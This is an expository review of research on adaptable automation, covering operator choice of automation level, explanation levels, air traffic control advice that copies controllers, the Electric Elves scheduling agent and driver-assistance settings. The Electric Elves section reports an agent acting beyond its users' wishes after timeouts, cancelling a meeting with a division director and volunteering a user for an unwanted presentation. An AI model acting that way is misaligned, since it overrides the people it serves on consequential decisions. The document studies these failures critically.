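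The preference for intermediate levels is harder to interpret. Which levels are intermediate depends on the range the designer offered, and operators may choose a middle level just because it is in the middle, as shoppers often do with three sizes of coffee. A stable preference also doesn't show that operators had found the level at which they worked best. An operator may stay at a level because it suits her, or because she can't spare the attention to try another.

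Anthony Andre and Christopher Wickens wrote about this gap between preference and performance in their 1995 article *When Users Want What's Not Best for Them*. To find out whether the gap applies to levels of automation, researchers need to compare people who choose their level with people who don't.

### Assigned levels and chosen levels

Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) attempted this comparison in two experiments in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*. Students watched vertical lines on a screen and listened to tones through headphones, trying to detect targets that were slightly shorter than the other lines and tones. A machine also judged each line and tone, and was right 90% of the time. In the first experiment, the students could choose among four ways of working with the machine.

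| Arrangement | How it works |
|---|---|
| Manual | The student answers without help |
| Second opinion | The student answers, sees the machine's answer, and may change her own |
| Split | Second opinion for the left side of the screen and the left earphone, veto for the right |
| Veto | The machine answers, and the student has three seconds to overrule it |

The researchers told the 36 students to pick whatever would give the best results and to switch as often as they liked. The students hardly used the split arrangement, which was most literally the middle of the scale but required them to follow two procedures at once. So people don't always choose the middle option, which makes the preference in the pooled experiments look more like a considered one. The students' time in the other three arrangements did not differ significantly. Some said they trusted their own decisions but found it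 reassuring to hear from a mostly accurate machine.

In the second experiment, Thropp and colleagues randomly assigned 32 new students to either the second opinion or the veto level, with no way to change. Students with veto were more accurate. The researchers then compared the two experiments and concluded that people did better with an assigned level than with a chosen one.

They measure accuracy with d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which expresses how well someone tells targets from non-targets. A d′ of zero means guessing. For a person who doesn't lean towards either answer, a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct and a d′ of 2 to about 84%. The last column of the table is a calculation: a machine that correctly identifies 90% of targets and 90% of non-targets has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56.

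| Average d′ | Students who chose | Students with an assigned level | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tones | 2.16 | 2.84 | 2.56 |
| Lines | 1.14 | 1.37 | 2.56 |

The first two columns are weaker evidence against choice than they appear. The researchers report no statistical test of the difference between the experiments. The averages for students who chose their level mix answers from before and after the machine's help, while those for students with an assigned level include only final answers. Nobody in the second experiment had to work manually, whereas students in the first could turn the help off and sometimes did. The students who could choose may have scored lower because they had less help, not because choosing distracted them. Thropp and colleagues mention other possible explanations: switching took effort, students didn't notice that they needed more help, or they preferred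 a style of working that wasn't the most effective.

Students with an assigned level beat the machine alone on the tones, so their judgement added something, but they did far worse than the machine on the lines. When students with second opinion worked only on the lines, their own answers had a d′ of 0.50, or roughly 60% correct. After seeing the machine's answers, they improved to 1.20, or roughly 73%, but they would have reached 90% by copying the machine every time.

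Students who could veto the machine's answers would have matched its performance by never using the veto. Their average d′ over both tasks was lower, at 2.27, so their vetoes made the results worse by overturning more correct answers than wrong ones.

Students who could choose adjusted in the right direction, but not far enough. They used veto more for the lines than for the tones, and more when they did both tasks at once (41% of the time) than when they did only one (30%). To choose well, they needed to know how often they were wrong compared with the machine, and people are poor judges of that when they can't tell a short flash from a slightly longer one.

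The study mainly examined attentional control, a person's ability to focus on one thing and to shift focus when necessary. The researchers gave a questionnaire on it to 303 students and recruited those with low or high scores for the experiments. They also asked all 303 how much of an imagined detection task they would want a computer to do. Students with low attentional control wanted 67.5% on average and those with high attentional control wanted 61.5%, a small but statistically significant difference.

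In actual use, students with low attentional control also spent more of their time in the veto arrangement (44%, against 29% for the others), but the relation between the trait and the chosen level was not statistically significant. Attentional control made no overall difference to accuracy. The abstract's description of the trait as "inversely proportional" to the preferred level is therefore too strong. A designer would learn very little from this questionnaire about how to set each operator's automation.

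Thropp and colleagues conclude that the amount of control operators want doesn't necessarily match what they need. That seems right for these students and this task, though mainly because of how their performance compares with the machine's. Extending the conclusion to experienced operators without evidence would be a mistake, since someone who has run a plant for ten years has had many more chances to learn where her judgement is better than the machine's.

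### Choosing how much explanation to see

An operator may also want to choose how much the machine explains. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) examined this choice in two experiments with students, expecting it to improve decisions. Someone who asks for an explanation presumably thinks it is worth having, and should read it more carefully than someone who gets it without asking.

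In each of 150 missions, students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to search an area. The better choice depended on conditions such as rain along the route and on three factors whose weights changed from mission to mission: travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was right 80% of the time. At low transparency, it showed how much weight it gave to each factor. At high transparency, it also showed its calculations, so a student could see, for instance, that the calculations left out the rain. Students did some missions at low transparency, some at high, and some with a free choice between the two.

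The 73 students in the first experiment chose high transparency on 39% of missions, and the 88 students in the second chose it on 43%. The researchers had expected more, because the extra information appeared at once and didn't clutter the screen. Students varied widely. In the second experiment, 21 never chose high transparency and 12 chose it every time.

Letting students choose the level of transparency did not make them better at telling good recommendations from bad ones than either fixed setting did. Having the choice raised their reported workload in the first experiment but not in the second. In the second experiment, students trusted the program more when they could choose than when transparency was fixed at the low level.

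The first experiment's results help explain why. At fixed low transparency, students wrongly overruled 12% of the program's correct recommendations. This false override rate fell to 8% at fixed high transparency and to 9% when they could choose. In 100 missions, of which 80 had a correct recommendation, students would wrongly overrule six or seven recommendations instead of about ten. But they did not catch more of the program's errors. They had mostly become more inclined to agree. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined these experiments with four earlier ones that used similar missions, they again found that showing everyone the calculations improved overall accuracy, but not by helping people catch the program's errors.

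In the first experiment, students tended to ask for the calculations on missions they found harder. They rated each mission's difficulty before deciding, and the missions for which they asked averaged 5.5 out of 10, against 3.9 for the rest. They hardly responded to the stakes, asking for the calculations on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, a difference that was not significant, even though a wrong choice on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus. This suggests that people ask for more information when a decision feels hard, which isn't always when a mistake would be serious. The weak response to risk may not hold outside the laboratory, where a mistake can mean losing a vehicle or a life rather than part of a bonus.

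The default may have mattered less here than with the robot arm's dial. The first experiment had no default, since students had to pick a setting before every mission. In the second, transparency was low unless the student clicked for more. The share of missions at high transparency was about the same in both experiments, although the share of students who never chose it rose from 16% to 24%. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

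The students were novices who were still improving when the experiments ended, and they probably both wanted the calculations and made mistakes on the harder missions. The researchers therefore hesitate to say that students chose high transparency too rarely. But the results undercut the hope that people will use the information better simply because they can choose.

### Machine advice that copies the controller

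Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically in the airspace studied here. Two aircraft that will come closer than this are in conflict, and the controller resolves the conflict by changing the course, speed or altitude of one or both. Software can calculate a resolution, but according to the doctoral thesis *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), several attempts to introduce such software have failed because controllers refused to accept it. One possible reason is that the software picks, for example, the shortest route, while controllers work by habits and rules of thumb and don't see why the software's choice differs from theirs.

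Strategic conformance is the degree to which a machine's way of solving problems matches that of its user. Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014), in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, wanted to know whether controllers would accept advice from a machine that matched them perfectly. Because nobody could build such a machine, they used recordings to simulate one.

Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part, with an average of 2.5 years of experience and a maximum of ten. They first worked through short traffic scenarios without advice. Each scenario contained one planned conflict. Each controller met the same conflict four times without knowing it, because the researchers had rotated the map and renamed the points where aircraft enter and leave. The researchers then studied how each controller had solved it.

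The same controllers later returned and worked with what they believed was an automated adviser, although no algorithm was involved. Half of the advice each controller received came from their own earlier solutions, and the other half came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict safely but differently. Controllers could accept the advice or reject it and do something else.

The experiment also varied the level of automation between 5 and 6 on the usual ten-step scale. At level 5, the advice took effect only if the controller approved it within 15 seconds. At level 6, it took effect after 15 seconds unless the controller vetoed it. The researchers merged the two levels in their statistical analysis, so the findings are about whose solution it was, not the level of automation.

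Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', agreed with them more, and responded to them faster. This is good evidence that style affects acceptance, because both kinds of advice worked and both supposedly came from the same machine. But the controllers rejected their own solutions in 25% of cases.

Artificial features of the setting may have affected the size of these results. Traffic moved at four times its real speed, and all aircraft stayed at one altitude, so controllers could not separate them vertically. The controllers also used an experimental display that marked safe and unsafe directions for the selected aircraft.

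### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

A rejection rate of 25% could mean that controllers are biased against machines, that they don't always solve the same conflict in the same way, or that the display didn't make the machine's proposal clear. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested all three explanations in 2015 in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees.

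To test for bias, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a human controller and the rest from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, so there were too few rejections to show a difference between the two sources. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human advice as somewhat safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same. Two participants said that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. An employer who only counted clicks on "accept" would miss this disagreement.

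The nine trainees used two versions of the display, one of which gave more information about the other aircraft. They found the machine's reasoning easier to understand with the richer display, but the choice of display made no difference to how often they accepted the advice. They accepted 14 of the 18 pieces of advice that matched their own style (77.8%) and 12 of the 18 that didn't (66.7%), a difference that was not significant. Response times didn't differ significantly either. For advice that didn't match, the median was 10.2 seconds with the simpler display and 13.3 seconds with the richer one.

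The researchers say they replicated the original finding, though with a much smaller effect. This overstates the result, because two extra acceptances among the trainees and almost none among the experienced controllers could easily be chance.

Inconsistency looks like the best explanation of the three. Whether a controller counted as consistent depended on how much detail the researchers compared. When faced with the same conflict four times, seven of the fourteen controllers always steered their chosen aircraft behind the other one, and four always steered it in front. Fewer were consistent in which aircraft they picked and which way they turned it. In a fourth study, which pooled the manual solutions from his experiments, Westin similarly concludes that controllers were consistent in their broad strategy but not in details such as turning left or right, or by how many degrees.

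A copy of one past solution therefore contains both the controller's style and some chance variation from that day, and a controller who rejects the copy may be rejecting the chance variation. In the Irish experiment, some of the advice counted as a controller's own was also an average of the four attempts, not an exact replay, so it could differ from anything he had done. The 25% may then be close to the rate at which controllers would disagree with themselves on another day, whoever gave the advice.

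Controllers' accounts of their own style can differ from what they do. In the Swedish conflict, seven controllers consistently sent aircraft A behind aircraft B, and one sent B behind A. When the researchers asked afterwards how they would prefer to solve it, none said A behind B, and four said B behind A. Their stated preferences were the opposite of their choices, even though they were trained and the task was central to their job. A designer who wanted to copy their style would have to choose between what they did and what they said they preferred.

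### Personal, group and optimal advice

The EU-funded MAHALO project replaced the recordings with machine learning. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it aimed to find out how conformance and transparency affect controllers' understanding, trust, acceptance and workload, and how well they solve conflicts. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports the results for 32 controllers, excluding two whose data contained errors. The 18 in Italy averaged 21 years of experience and the 14 in Sweden averaged 16.5.

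Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand (six scenarios, six times each). The researchers used these solutions to prepare two of the three kinds of advice.

- **Personal advice** followed the individual controller. The researchers had planned to train a neural network for each person, but six solutions per scenario were too few, so they worked out each controller's pattern themselves.
- **Group advice** came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers.
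- **Optimal advice** came from a program that learnt by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour, with no data from the controllers.

Four to six weeks later, the controllers returned and received all three kinds of advice in two of the scenarios. They could accept the advice as given, change it a little or change it a lot, and in Sweden they could also reject it. The study therefore has no single acceptance rate to compare with the 75% from Ireland. Controllers also rated their agreement with each piece of advice, and the ratings followed no single pattern.

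| Site and scenario | Agreement with the advice |
|---|---|
| Italy, first scenario | Optimal above personal and group |
| Italy, second scenario | No overall difference |
| Sweden, first scenario | Personal and optimal above group |
| Sweden, second scenario | Personal and group above optimal |

Response times differed in only one of the four cases, the first Swedish scenario, where controllers responded faster to personal advice than to group advice.

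Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable. The table supports this only in part, since personal advice never did significantly better than both alternatives, and in the first Italian scenario it did worse than the optimal advice. One reason may be that six examples gave an unreliable picture of a controller's style, because most controllers varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction and how far. In that Italian scenario, controllers rated the optimal advice as more like their own way of working than the advice modelled on them.

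Another reason is that "optimal" meant different things at the two sites. The target separation between aircraft was 6.6 and 7.7 nautical miles in the two Italian scenarios, but 10.7 and 10.5 in the Swedish ones, about twice the legal minimum. In Italy the program also gave its advice early and recommended a small turn of about 15 degrees, while in Sweden it waited longer than most controllers would have. Both programs were designed to avoid conflicts and detours, but they differed because the researchers had given them different options for timing and distance.

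Controllers liked the optimal advice better when its passing distance was close to the margin they usually keep. In the second Italian scenario, with the fullest explanation on screen, the half of the controllers whose usual margin was nearest to the program's changed the passing distance by a median of zero miles, and the other half by a median of 2.57 miles. The corresponding medians in the second Swedish scenario were 1.05 and 3.24 miles.

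This also helps explain why controllers did not accept advice more often when it was more transparent. The researchers presented the advice as a line on the screen, with a diagram of safe and unsafe directions, or with the diagram and a written explanation that stated the passing distance. The format had no significant overall effect, and if anything, fuller explanations lowered acceptance, which the researchers had expected them to raise. A controller who reads that the advice is based on a passing distance of 10.5 miles can see at once that she would have chosen seven. The researchers came to think that an explanation should help the controller decide whether the advice suits the situation, even if she then rejects it.

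### When the habit is not the best solution

*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* presents the thinking behind MAHALO as a grid with four boxes. Advice that the controller understands is "Perfect AI" if it matches her style and "Peculiar AI" if it doesn't. The paper describes matching advice as "doing the right thing" and advice that doesn't match as "doing a strange thing". The labels are informal, but they treat what the controller would have done as the standard of what is right, and the problems with copying controllers start with that assumption.

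Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller's habits lead to a poor solution in 4 of every 100 conflicts. A machine that copies her perfectly will make her faster and perhaps reduce her workload. But it will also propose the same four poor solutions, and she will probably accept them because they look right to her. A machine with its own method might also be wrong four times in 100, but usually in different conflicts, so she would have a chance of catching its mistakes, and its advice would sometimes alert her to her own.

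Westin and colleagues, who invented strategic conformance, accept in the 2015 paper that the concept has nothing to do with the quality of decisions and that applying it will sometimes reproduce human errors. Westin's thesis also raises the ethical concern that a machine that works in its user's style can gain acceptance and trust however well or badly it performs. Users find this hard to detect, because an adviser that agrees with them seems competent.

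A machine that reinforces each controller's personal style could also make it harder for controllers to hand traffic over to each other. The person taking over has to understand what the last one was doing and why, which is easier when both follow common procedures.

The case for conformance is strongest when a new system arrives. Controllers need to use a machine before they trust it, but may not use it without that trust. Advice in their own style could get them to start. The 2015 paper proposes that the machine first follow the controller's style closely, then move away from it as trust grows, eventually teaching better solutions. None of the experiments tested this plan, and the MAHALO results give some reason to doubt it, since controllers with decades of experience changed advice that strayed from their usual margin. The plan is also somewhat underhand if the controller doesn't know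 about it. She would trust the machine because its advice matched her own choices, which is little evidence that the advice is right when it differs.

The MAHALO researchers suggest a more open option, in which the controller sets a few limits, above all the passing distance, and the machine finds the best solution within them. The advice then reflects the controller's preference without copying everything they habitually do. The researchers also see little point in personalising advice where the goal is clear and nobody disputes the best solution.

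In air traffic control, the shortest route isn't always the best one, because a wider margin adds safety but makes the flight longer. An aircraft that leaves its course at 15 degrees and returns at the same angle, over a stretch of 50 nautical miles, flies about 1.8 miles further than on a straight course. At 30 degrees it flies 7.7 miles further. A controller who regularly orders the bigger turn may have learnt from experience that pilots respond late and winds change. Or he may have picked it up from his instructor, as some researchers think controllers do with their styles. His past solutions look the same in both cases, so a machine that learns from them can't distinguish good judgement from a habit that makes flights longer than necessary.

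## An office assistant that decides when to ask its user

A record of how a controller solves conflicts doesn't show which ones she would want to decide herself. An assistant that can act alone needs this kind of information about its user, and the most direct way to get it is to ask. Researchers at the University of Southern California tried that in a project called Electric Elves. Each member of their group had a software agent named Friday that rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered lunch. This was adaptive automation, because the software determined each time whether to act or to ask.

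Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, say that the most frequent and most difficult decision for the assistant, Friday, was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. If not, Friday could postpone the meeting and tell the other attendees' Fridays. The user usually knew better than Friday whether she would be on time, but asking her interrupted her work, and she might not answer while her colleagues waited in the meeting room.

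### What the first version learned

The first Friday learned from its user's answers. Whenever a decision came up, it recorded a dozen or so facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether she wanted it to make such decisions by itself in future. From each set of answers it built a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests that sorts new cases by their resemblance to old ones. One tree predicted what the user would do, and the other predicted her stated preference for automation in each case, that is, whether she wanted to be asked.

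Early tests went well, but when the tree's output was to ask, Friday waited indefinitely for a reply. Colleagues arrived at meetings and wasted time waiting for news that never came. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted on its own. They ran this version around the clock, and it made some serious mistakes.

- Milind Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the director of his division, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
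- David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out and it had to choose something.
- One Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly but took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give, again after a poor generalisation and a timeout.

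The time limit returned decisions to Friday in exactly the cases where the tree predicted that the user wanted to make them. On the ten-step scale, it moved Friday from level 5 (approval) to something close to level 6 (veto). The limit was also the same for a lunch order and a meeting with the director.

### Planning for silence

The researchers replaced the one-off choice between asking and acting with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that each either give someone the decision or change the deadline. Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if she hasn't replied, and decide for itself if she still hasn't replied by then. The sequence stops as soon as somebody makes the decision.

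Earlier systems needed such plans less because their designers expected prompt replies. Scerri and colleagues cite LookOut, a calendar assistant from 1999 by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz. It compared the expected benefit of acting with that of asking, but did not allow for a user who never answered.

To compare strategies, Friday needs four inputs.

- **The quality of each party's decision.** This is the average value of the outcome, weighted by probability, so that a rare but disastrous mistake lowers it a good deal.
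- **The chance of a reply by a given time.** Users took about five minutes on average to answer a message on their workstation and an hour on a handheld device. They took about two days to say whether they would give a presentation.
- **The cost of waiting.** For a meeting, this rises quickly once people are in the room.
- **The cost and benefit of a delay.** Postponing a meeting annoys people, but it gives the user more time to reply before anyone is kept waiting.

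For the strategy "ask, then act at time T", the expected utility (the average value of the result after subtracting the costs) is:

EU = Σ p(t) · [Q_user − W(t)] + P(no reply by T) · [Q_agent − W(T)]

The sum runs over all times t up to T. Here p(t) is the chance that the reply comes at time t, Q is the quality of a decision, and W is the penalty for having waited that long.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user's decision is worth 20 points and Friday's is worth 10. There is a 60% chance that she replies within ten minutes, and the wait then subtracts 1 point on average. There is a 20% chance that she replies after half an hour, which subtracts 15 points, and a 20% chance that she replies after an hour, which subtracts 40. Waiting the full ten minutes subtracts 3.

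| Strategy (invented numbers) | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always act | 10 | 10 |
| Always ask, and wait | 0.6 × (20 − 1) + 0.2 × (20 − 15) + 0.2 × (20 − 40) | 8.4 |
| Ask, then act after ten minutes | 0.6 × (20 − 1) + 0.4 × (10 − 3) | 14.2 |

Asking first is best because it usually gets the user's better decision and avoids the long waits. Postponing the meeting can improve the result further. Suppose Friday postpones it after ten minutes, which loses 2 points but leaves nobody waiting, and decides for itself if half an hour passes without a reply. The expected utility is then 0.6 × 19 + 0.2 × (20 − 3 − 2) + 0.2 × (10 − 3 − 2) = 15.4. If postponing would lose more than 5 points, as it might for a full lecture room, Friday should not postpone.

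By the same reasoning, Friday should stop waiting when the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the user's decision over its own. After ten minutes in the example, her decision is still worth 10 points more, but waiting for it would lose another 24.5 points on average. Scerri and colleagues also show that if waiting loses points at a steady rate and a reply is as likely in the next minute as in any other, an agent that was right to ask should never take the decision back, because its prospects are the same after fifty minutes as after one. A time limit makes sense only when one of these assumptions fails, for example because the losses accelerate or the user has probably gone home.

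### How Friday found the best strategy

The best strategy changes when the user leaves her office, so Friday couldn't choose one in advance. The researchers used a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations (called states), the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward or penalty for every step. Friday's model of a single meeting had 2,800 states, which recorded details such as the time, the user's location, and whether she had replied.

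A standard algorithm then calculates the value of each state. It adds the immediate reward of each action to the average value of the states that may follow, keeps the best action, and repeats the calculation until the values settle. This produces a policy, which gives one action for every state. In one such policy, Friday asks the user, waits if she doesn't reply, and in a later state postpones the meeting by 15 minutes on its own.

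The penalties in the model were meant to prevent the earlier failures. A wrong cancellation carried a heavy penalty, so Friday would ask before cancelling. The penalty could rise with each further delay and was infinite for a fourth, which ruled out another run of fifty delays.

In the model, the value of asking first depends heavily on the meeting and on where the user is. For a small meeting in which she is an active participant, acting alone is worth 14.8, while asking and then acting is worth 41.9 if she is in her office and 31.4 if she is away from the department. For a large meeting in which she is a passive participant, both options are worth 14.6 if she is away, so asking adds nothing.

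Asking and waiting indefinitely scores far worse everywhere, with values as low as −2 × 10¹⁷. The values are this low because the researchers assume that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, far beyond the harm that lateness really does. It makes sense for Friday to take over eventually, but the assumption practically guarantees that it will.

### What happened in use and in simulation

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, counting regular meetings cancelled for travel. Friday usually made half or more of those delays by itself. The group also held seven auctions to choose presenters for research meetings. The software picked the presenter in five, and humans picked in the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

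Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated the four kinds of mistake. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary. However, the people who built the system were among its users, and they did not run the old and new versions side by side or measure satisfaction. The study gives much better evidence that the new method removed the worst failures than that it chose the best moment to ask.

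The auctions also showed that the full method isn't always necessary. Since the costs and the pattern of bids hardly changed from one auction to the next, the researchers replaced the decision process with three lines of code that implemented "ask, then act". In a test on three recorded auctions, the short program closed the bidding within hours of when the full model did.

In simulations with between 3 and 25 possible decision-makers and randomly chosen abilities, reply times and penalties, the best strategy involved more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. When waiting did little harm, the agent did best to hand the decision to the most capable party and leave it there. When waiting did a lot of harm, the agent did best to give that party a brief chance to decide and then take over. Longer sequences of transfers were useful mainly when the harm from waiting was moderate.

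The researchers also varied the penalties in Friday's model and counted the states in which it would ask its user. It asked in the most states when the penalties were moderate. When the penalty for rescheduling was small, Friday could risk a mistake, and when it was very large, Friday could safely leave the meeting where it was. Giving more weight to colleagues' time had a similar effect for a different reason. Friday's decisions were poor when that weight was high, but waiting for better ones would have taken too much of the colleagues' time. Friday would therefore consult its user less when the stakes were highest, which would surprise a user who expects to be consulted more as they rise.

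### Where the user's preference comes in

The first version asked users directly which decisions they wanted to make. The second represented their preferences mostly through numbers that the researchers set, such as the penalty for interrupting someone by phone or the value of colleagues' time. These numbers determine how often Friday asks. A user who hates interruptions would need different numbers from one who hates surprises, and few people could express their wishes as a reward function.

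The researchers therefore let users add constraints in ordinary terms. Some constraints forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. Others required it to ask the user in situations such as when the user was in their office at the time of a meeting and knew that they would always answer. Friday followed these constraints even when its model assigned a higher expected utility to another action.

Constraints are a good way for a user to express a firm preference, because she doesn't have to wait for the software to learn it from its mistakes. But they cover only the cases she thinks of. Together, the users wrote ten distinct constraints, more than any one of them was able or willing to write alone. These removed 1,180 of the 2,760 states in one version of the model but still left many strategies open.

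The expected-utility model also has no term for a user's wish to make a decision herself. In the model, her answer is useful only because it is assumed to be right, so Friday has less reason to ask as its own decisions improve. That is reasonable for a routine delay, but it may be wrong for a presentation, where the decision depends on whether the user is willing to give it. A rule requiring Friday to ask can protect such decisions if the user remembers to add one.

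Some users adapted to the software by arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting. Others disliked having their location shown on a web page. *Electric Elves*, a 2008 retrospective by Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, lists adjustable autonomy, privacy and social norms among the project's main lessons.

### Few examples and missing feedback

Learning each user's preferences would avoid much of this guesswork, but it takes many examples. If a user has approved five cancellations in a row, she might still object to as many as 45% of similar ones, at the usual 95% confidence. To rule out an objection rate above 5%, Friday would need about 60 approvals in a row, and some users had fewer than 20 meetings in the seven months.

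Even 60 approvals help only if the next case resembles them. A tree trained on examples in which the user cancelled several short one-on-one meetings may treat a meeting with the director the same way. This could happen because the data don't include the director's rank, or because rank never made a difference in the examples.

A system that rarely asks has even less to learn from. If a user would refuse one request in ten, an assistant that asks her about only five requests has a 59% chance of hearing no refusal. It may then stop asking and lose its main way of discovering the mistake. An assistant that asks too often doesn't have this problem, since each unnecessary question produces another answer.

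*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) builds this difficulty into a model for robots and self-driving cars. The machine can leave an action to a human, ask for approval first, act while a human watches, or act unsupervised. It receives approvals and refusals only when it asks, overrides only when someone is watching, and no feedback when it acts unsupervised. It uses what it has learned to choose the level with the highest expected efficiency, counting the human help required.

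The machine can learn about a new level of automation only by trying it, which could be dangerous. Basich and colleagues propose "gated exploration", in which the machine needs a human's permission before it tries a level that its current settings forbid. They also recommend tighter initial limits where failure would have serious consequences. Gated exploration doesn't solve the problem of missing feedback at the highest level of automation, where the machine works unsupervised and can no longer tell when its user changes her mind. Occasionally asking a question whose answer the machine could already predict would help, but only if the user reads it instead of approving it from habit. The Elves' formula would rarely justify such a question, because it includes an answer's value for the present decision but not what the machine would learn for later ones.

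### Language models that ask before acting

Developers can now get around the shortage of examples by simulating users. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model on 25,000 synthetic conversations that include ambiguous requests, with rewards for both when it asks and what it asks. The trained model's success rate was 80% higher than the original model's and about 5% higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.0, a commercial model. This kind of training can teach an agent to notice that a request lacks a date or a budget, but it can't teach the agent which decisions a particular person wants to make themselves.

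*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) returns to an explicit calculation much like the Elves'. Its assistant, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then generates answers she might give to a possible question and estimates how much better it could act with each one. It asks only if the estimated improvement over acting at once is greater than a penalty for asking.

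The tests of REVOIR used simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone who has an unstated preference for non-dairy milk. When its prompt included example users, REVOIR satisfied 59% of those users' preferences and 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly as many as an agent that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions. Asking more questions did not lead to better results in these tests, though real users may answer less helpfully than simulated ones.

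In a separate test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked less when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods. Asking less makes sense when mistakes are easy to undo. A user can correct a wrong answer in a few words, but a cancelled meeting with the director may take weeks to rearrange.

The value assigned to the user's time still makes a large difference. *LHAW* (2026) tests agents on long tasks with missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 64.9% of the checkpoints when its instructions described the user as a supervisor it could consult, and 56% when they described her as an executive whose time was more expensive, although each question it asked then helped more. Whoever writes that description sets a level of automation, much as the Elves' designers did when they set a penalty for a phone call.

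In REVOIR's model, the user answers every question. That assumption is safe with a simulated user, but a real user may not reply, which is the problem that made the first Friday fail. An agent that sends a question to someone on a plane needs a plan for what to do if no reply comes.

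## Driver assistance that drivers keep, adjust or switch off

Cars also interrupt drivers with warnings, but a driver who finds one annoying can often turn it off permanently. The carmaker chooses the default setting, but the driver may change it in the first week and never think about it again.

Some cars keep the last setting when the engine stops, so researchers can study these choices without asking drivers about them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, has sent observers to dealers' service centres to record which systems customers had left on.

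### What drivers leave on

Front crash prevention warns of an imminent collision with the vehicle ahead, and most versions also brake if the driver doesn't (automatic emergency braking). Lane departure systems warn a driver who drifts out of the lane without signalling, and many also steer the car back. According to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017), only 51% of 983 vehicles had their lane system on, compared with 90% or more for other crash avoidance systems.

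*Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) describes a second round of observations from 2023, covering 2,384 vehicles from six manufacturers at ten dealerships around Washington, DC.

| System | Vehicles observed | Share with the system on |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 293 | 93% |
| Lane departure warning or prevention | 2,384 | 87% |
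| Visual speed warning | 1,214 | 70% |
| Audible speed warning | 763 | 14% |

The 93% in the first row covers only the few vehicles in which drivers could switch emergency braking off and have it stay off. Most newer vehicles either don't let drivers disable it or turn it on again at the next start.

The rise in the use of lane systems from 51% to 87% overstates the change, because about two thirds of the second sample were Mazdas and Volvos, whose drivers rarely turn the system off. But use also rose among Ford, Honda and Volvo drivers taken separately, so some of the increase is real.

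One likely reason is that the newer systems do more. Nearly all the vehicles in the second round could steer themselves back into the lane, compared with 44% in the first. Systems that could steer were 54% more likely to be switched on than those that could only warn, although just 22 vehicles had warning-only systems. These drivers seem to favour the higher level of automation, unlike many users of robot arms. With a warning, the driver hears a noise and still has to make the small steering correction that the other systems make automatically.

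Ease of switching off may matter too. Lane systems controlled through a settings menu were 15% more likely to be on than those with a button, after allowing for manufacturer and other differences. But the Mazdas suggest that making a system harder to turn off does little when drivers already like it. Some had a menu and others had a button that switched the system off until the driver turned it back on, and 99% or more of both groups had it on.

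The low figure for audible speed warnings is the hardest to interpret, because the default may explain much of it. According to the manual for the 2017 Mazda CX-5, the car leaves the factory with the speed limit display on and the warning off. Among the Mazdas observed, 77% had the display on, 22% had the visual warning on and 2% had the audible one on. Some of these drivers had presumably never opened the menu.

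Survey answers also suggest that default settings lead some drivers to switch off speed warnings. Cox and colleagues cite a survey in which over 60% of drivers were open to keeping an audible warning on. 80% would accept one that sounded at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% would accept one at 1 or 2 mph over. The Mazda and Honda models whose factory settings are known start warning as soon as the car exceeds the limit. Drivers who turned the sound off may have been rejecting that threshold, and more of them might have kept it on if it had started at 5 or 10 mph over.

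### Why drivers switch systems off

A collision warning sounds rarely, and usually for a reason the driver can see, whereas a lane warning sounds whenever someone changes lanes without indicating. To use invented numbers, a driver who does this five times a day and drifts dangerously once in five years would hear about 9,000 unnecessary lane warnings for each useful one.

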